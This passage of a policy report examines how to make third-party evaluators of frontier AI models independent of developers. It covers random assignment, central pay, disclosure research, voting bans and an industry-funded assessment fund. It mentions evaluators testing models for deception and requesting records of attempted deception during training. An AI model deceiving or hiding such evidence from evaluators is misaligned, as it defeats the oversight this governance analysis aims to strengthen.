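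Restricting a developer's power to nominate its own evaluator is harder, because lawmakers must also decide who should choose instead. Of the laws already passed, only Connecticut's clearly gives some of that choice to a public body, and only for a pilot. Where evaluators must be licensed or designated, developers can still choose among them, but from a shorter list.

None of the texts clearly addresses a developer's power to decide whether to invite an evaluator back. The Forum's letter comes closest, but an evaluator with guaranteed funding could still lose access to unreleased models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotation as one possible way to keep evaluators from becoming too close to a developer over repeated engagements. An evaluator that knew its term would end after two assessments would have less to gain from a lenient second report. But it might still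 hope to return after a break, and its staff might hope for jobs at the developer. AEF-1's checklist has no question about jobs that staff hope for but haven't yet discussed with anyone, and it would be hard to write one that people could answer honestly.

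## Which arrangements make a panel with developer-affiliated members more independent?

The rules for AI evaluators mostly require them to disclose their ties rather than end them. Other fields have also changed who picks and pays the evaluator, or barred conflicted members from voting. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India, in which the same audit firms reported far more honestly under different incentives.

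### Random assignment, central pay and re-checks

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

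The economists assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse the auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the tests and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

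Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than the cost of proper measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

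Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which cut the rate from 29% to roughly 5%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest people, which matters for AI evaluation because few other people are available.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but almost entirely at the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gave preliminary results from another experiment that roughly doubled government inspections. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. An honest report seems to change a company's behaviour mainly when the company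 expects someone to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting, so rotation alone probably wouldn't make AI evaluators independent.

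The economists tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator later required random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. It also required a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Both organisations were involved in the research, so they had some interest in showing that it made a difference.

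### What AI evaluation could copy

Flat fees from a central fund would be the easiest part to copy, because they require no extra access to a developer's systems. The fees would have to cover the cost of the work, because an underpaid evaluator could save money by running fewer tests, much as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

Gujarat's experiment with random assignment involved only 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, so having only a few dozen organisations need not rule it out for AI. Specialisation is the bigger obstacle. Any competent auditor can measure a factory's waste water, but a biosecurity group can't replace a team that studies deception. A scheme for AI would have to draw lots among the organisations qualified to test for a particular risk, and there may be only three or four of them. Even then, the developer could no longer count on getting the most lenient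 one.

The developer could vet every organisation in the pool for security before the draw, because afterwards it could use security as an excuse to reject a tough evaluator. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluators, who can spend weeks learning how a developer works. They would also limit how many outsiders handle sensitive material, though they would give evaluators more time to become friendly with the staff.

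Re-checking an AI model would be easier in one way than re-checking a factory's emissions, because emissions change from day to day, while a developer can save an exact copy of a model. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version. But evaluators have no agreed way to measure deception, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions. Developers would also object to giving more people access. The second team could work from the first team's records, which are less sensitive than the model, or a government institute with secure facilities could do the re-checks. But a team that saw only the records would miss whatever the first team had failed to test.

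Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky for most evaluations. If they earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they might report what they expected that team to say. A fund could instead pay them for finding flaws planted in a test model, because the fund would know what the flaws were.

Gujarat's regulator could also order factories to accept the auditor they were given, whereas a developer in a voluntary programme could leave if it disliked the result of the draw. Random assignment would probably need to be required by law, or at least by a contract that the developer couldn't easily end.

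### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge a tie for themselves, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that it can make biased advice even worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment in more detail. Of the 147 students who took part, some estimated the value of six jars of coins after a brief look from about three feet away, and the others examined the jars closely and advised them.

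Estimators earned more for accurately estimating the value of jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's earnings per round |
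|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the values advisers suggested by $4, but estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Advisers may also have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had warned the estimators.

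The evidence that disclosure hurt the estimators is weaker. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, because the inflated advice happened to offset students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Their individual estimates were further from the truth, but the drop in their earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Cain describes a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

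*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists Sunita Sah's successful 2019 replication of a later version of this research. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure affected the people they advised. So the effect on advisers seems fairly reliable, while the harm to their audience is less certain.

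Other researchers asked whether the bad effects of disclosure would persist in more realistic conditions. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested disclosure together with sanctions. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisers compete for clients and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers have a reputation to protect. AI evaluators also compete for clients, but their clients are mostly developers, who may value a different kind of reputation than the public does.

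Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. AI evaluation is more like medicine than like these experiments, because an evaluator who goes easy on a developer may sincerely believe her own report.

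Disclosure probably does less harm in AI evaluation than in the coin experiment, because evaluators sign public reports that other experts can criticise, whereas the students who gave advice were anonymous. But readers, like the estimators in the experiment, still have to decide how much to discount the advice.

Disclosure is more useful when it goes to someone who can act on it, such as a chair who can move a conflicted evaluator to another chapter. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of just revealing them. A panel could also get a second opinion. Robertson (2011) found that having an unbiased adviser did more than anything else to help laypeople decide well. A short review by an evaluator without ties might therefore help readers more than a longer list of the first evaluator's ties, though the reviewer would need access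 to much of the same evidence.

### Letting conflicted members speak but not vote

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which Bak-Coleman cites, bar conflicted members of their guideline panels from voting. They also generally want the chair and most members to be free of relevant ties. An AI panel could apply the same voting rule to a member who consults for Google. She could explain why a test was likely to miss a dangerous ability, but she would not vote.

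The FDA can grant a waiver that lets an outside adviser with a financial conflict take part if it decides that its need for her expertise outweighs the potential conflict. It must publish the nature and size of her interest and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. Congress made the agency cut back on waivers in 2007 but lifted the limit in 2012, after complaints that committees were struggling to fill seats.

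A published waiver for an AI panel might record that a member owned $40,000 of Anthropic shares and that only two other candidates had tested similar models. Critics could then name experts the panel had overlooked. But if the panel granted its own waivers, it could easily treat every convenient candidate as essential. A public body outside the panel would be a better judge, and could require the member to sell the shares first.

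A small example shows how much a few affiliated votes can matter. Suppose nine members decide by majority whether a model is safe enough to release. Each unaffiliated member votes yes with probability 0.5 and each affiliated member with probability 0.8, all independently. With no affiliated members, the panel approves release half the time.

With two affiliated members, the chance that the panel votes yes depends on how many of those two vote yes and whether the other seven members supply the remaining votes needed.

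| Affiliated yes votes | Chance of this | Yes votes needed from the other seven | Chance of getting them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2² = 0.04 | At least 5 | 29/128 = 0.227 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | At least 4 | 64/128 = 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.8² = 0.64 | At least 3 | 99/128 = 0.773 | 0.495 |

The products add up to 0.66. With four affiliated members and five others, the same method gives

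0.0016 × 0.031 + 0.0256 × 0.188 + 0.1536 × 0.500 + 0.4096 × 0.813 + 0.4096 × 0.969 = 0.81.

The panel would then approve about four models in five, even though its five unaffiliated members were evenly balanced.

In this model, barring affiliated members from voting completely solves the problem. If the two affiliated members can't vote, the other seven vote yes half the time, and the same is true of the other five if four members can't vote. But if only one member steps back, the remaining eight tie 27% of the time.

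But the calculation assumes that members don't influence each other. Suppose the two affiliated members can't vote, but their arguments raise each of the other seven members' chance of voting yes from 0.5 to 0.6. The panel then says yes with probability 0.71, compared with 0.66 if the two had voted but persuaded nobody, and 0.82 if they had voted and persuaded the others. So the voting ban removes only about a third of the increase from 0.5.

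A panel could limit the influence of developer-affiliated members by having unaffiliated members write down their views before the discussion. Affiliated members could then answer questions and leave before the others deliberate. This might leave nobody to correct a technical mistake, so the panel should be able to call the affiliated members back with specific questions.

The model also doesn't measure whether affiliated members are wrong. They may vote yes more often because they understand the safeguards better, in which case excluding them would make the panel's decisions worse. Researchers could check this by comparing both groups' past votes with how the AI models later behaved.

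### Who should pick the members?

Barring developer-affiliated members from voting doesn't help much if the developer has chosen the other voters. A public body could instead choose them and let the developer object for reasons such as a risk of leaks. The number of objections would need a limit, because a developer that could reject four of five qualified organisations would in effect choose the fifth. If the developer had only one objection and had to explain it, it could still exclude the evaluator it feared most, but it would have little control over the replacement.

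Arbitration offers another way to choose members. The American Arbitration Association often sends both sides the same list of names. Each side strikes the people it doesn't want and ranks the rest, and the association appoints from the names that remain. If the list has nine names and each side can strike three, at least three remain. On an evaluation panel, the developer could strike an expert it considers hostile, and the other side could strike one it considers too friendly to the developer.

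If panels were chosen by letting each side strike names from a list, someone would have to represent the public, perhaps a government testing institute, because an AI evaluation has no obvious other side. The method also works badly with short lists, since if each side struck two of five qualified organisations, only one might remain. Striking names also tends to remove people with well-known views, including an evaluator who gained attention by finding a serious problem. The method would probably work better for choosing individual panel members, such as academics, than for choosing among specialist organisations.

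A third party could also appoint the panel's members without consulting the developer. Members would then not owe their seats to the developer, but the third party might have its own reasons to please developers or know too little to recognise a good evaluator. It could take technical advice when drawing up a list of candidates, then pick from the list at random, so that neither its advisers nor the developer controlled the final choice.

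Robertson also suggests blinding experts to which side they are working for. An evaluator inside OpenAI's offices knows whose model she is testing, but a second team could review transcripts from several companies' models with the names removed. The blinding would be imperfect, because models often mention their maker or have a recognisable style.

### Waiting periods between jobs

An evaluator can still hope for a job at the developer even with blinding and random selection. A cooling-off period would make that prospect less tempting. American auditing has had such a rule since 2002. An accounting firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on the company's audit during the previous year.

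The accounting rule penalises the firm, which would be dangerous in AI evaluation. If an organisation lost the right to assess a developer whenever one of its staff moved there, the developer could get rid of a tough evaluator by hiring someone from its team. A promise by the developer not to hire its assessors for a year would be better. But staff might resent losing their best job prospects, and agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers can break competition law. California, where several evaluators and developers are based, also voids most contracts that restrict where people can work next. Lawmakers would probably have to write an exception.

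Waiting periods for people who leave a developer can deprive a panel of much of the knowledge that makes them useful, since someone who left a year ago may know little about the developer's newest models. During the waiting period, she could still answer the panel's technical questions without writing its conclusions. Her shares may remain a conflict of interest for longer than her old job does. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their equity until a certain period has passed. A panel could therefore make her wait until she had sold her shares, however long ago she left.

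### Publishing dissents and refusals

If a panel of nine approves a model by five votes to four, readers should know that the vote was close. A dissenting report would let the four explain which evidence worried them. It would also make it harder for affiliated members to talk others into vague wording that hides a disagreement. The developer shouldn't be able to redact the dissent more heavily than the main report.

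Dissents can also help the developer. An affiliated member could write one to cast doubt on a harsh but correct finding, and the developer could quote it in its publicity. Members without ties to the developer may not dissent if they fear they won't be invited back. Dissent is also harder within a single evaluation organisation, where a junior researcher would be contradicting her own employer. The organisation could let staff record disagreements anonymously, but in a team of six, colleagues would probably guess who wrote them.

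Evaluators should also be able to say publicly what information a developer refused to show them. Transluce already has this right at OpenAI. Publishing a refused request can reveal a secret, for example if the request names an unreleased model. The evaluator could instead publish a general description, such as "records of attempted deception during training", and give the full version to a public body.

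A developer could also answer a request too late instead of refusing it, so the evaluator should publish the dates when it requested and received material. A harder problem is that evaluators may stop asking for things they expect the developer to refuse. A standard list of requests for every assessment would help, because evaluators would then have to explain any request they left out.

A developer's refusal to share evidence should also affect the panel's conclusion. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. A standard for AI evaluations could similarly stop an evaluator from calling a risk low if the developer had withheld essential evidence. This would give the developer a reason to provide access, since a report without a conclusion would do little to reassure customers. But applying the rule strictly could leave the public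 with no conclusion about some of the most important models.

### A common fund for evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Five companies paying $30 million each would provide $150 million, enough to support many more evaluators than the field has now.

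An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators, approve testing methods and rotate evaluators after they had worked with one company for a set period. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund as a precedent, because a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. They also hope that insurers will eventually charge less to companies that pass credible assessments, though they accept that AI risks would be hard to price.

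The amount based on capital spending would need adjusting, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and could pay less than a company that builds its own data centres, even if their models were more dangerous. A levy on all computing spending would be fairer, but companies would have to reveal figures they prefer to keep private.

The Gujarat experiment's results support central payment, but not necessarily a fund that the industry controls. The economists raised the money themselves, so the factories couldn't threaten to withdraw it. AI companies could threaten to stop contributing to an industry fund if it kept choosing evaluators they disliked. They also share some interests, such as avoiding expensive new safety rules, and could push the fund towards evaluators who agreed with them. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to stop paying. Giving the companies no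 vote on the choice of evaluators would limit their influence further, though they might then be slower to share technical advice.

Evaluators with secure funding would still need access to the models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure testing environments and encrypted methods that would let evaluators analyse a model without being able to copy it. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A nonprofit could publicly name a company that denied an evaluator access, but probably only a government could make the company restore it.
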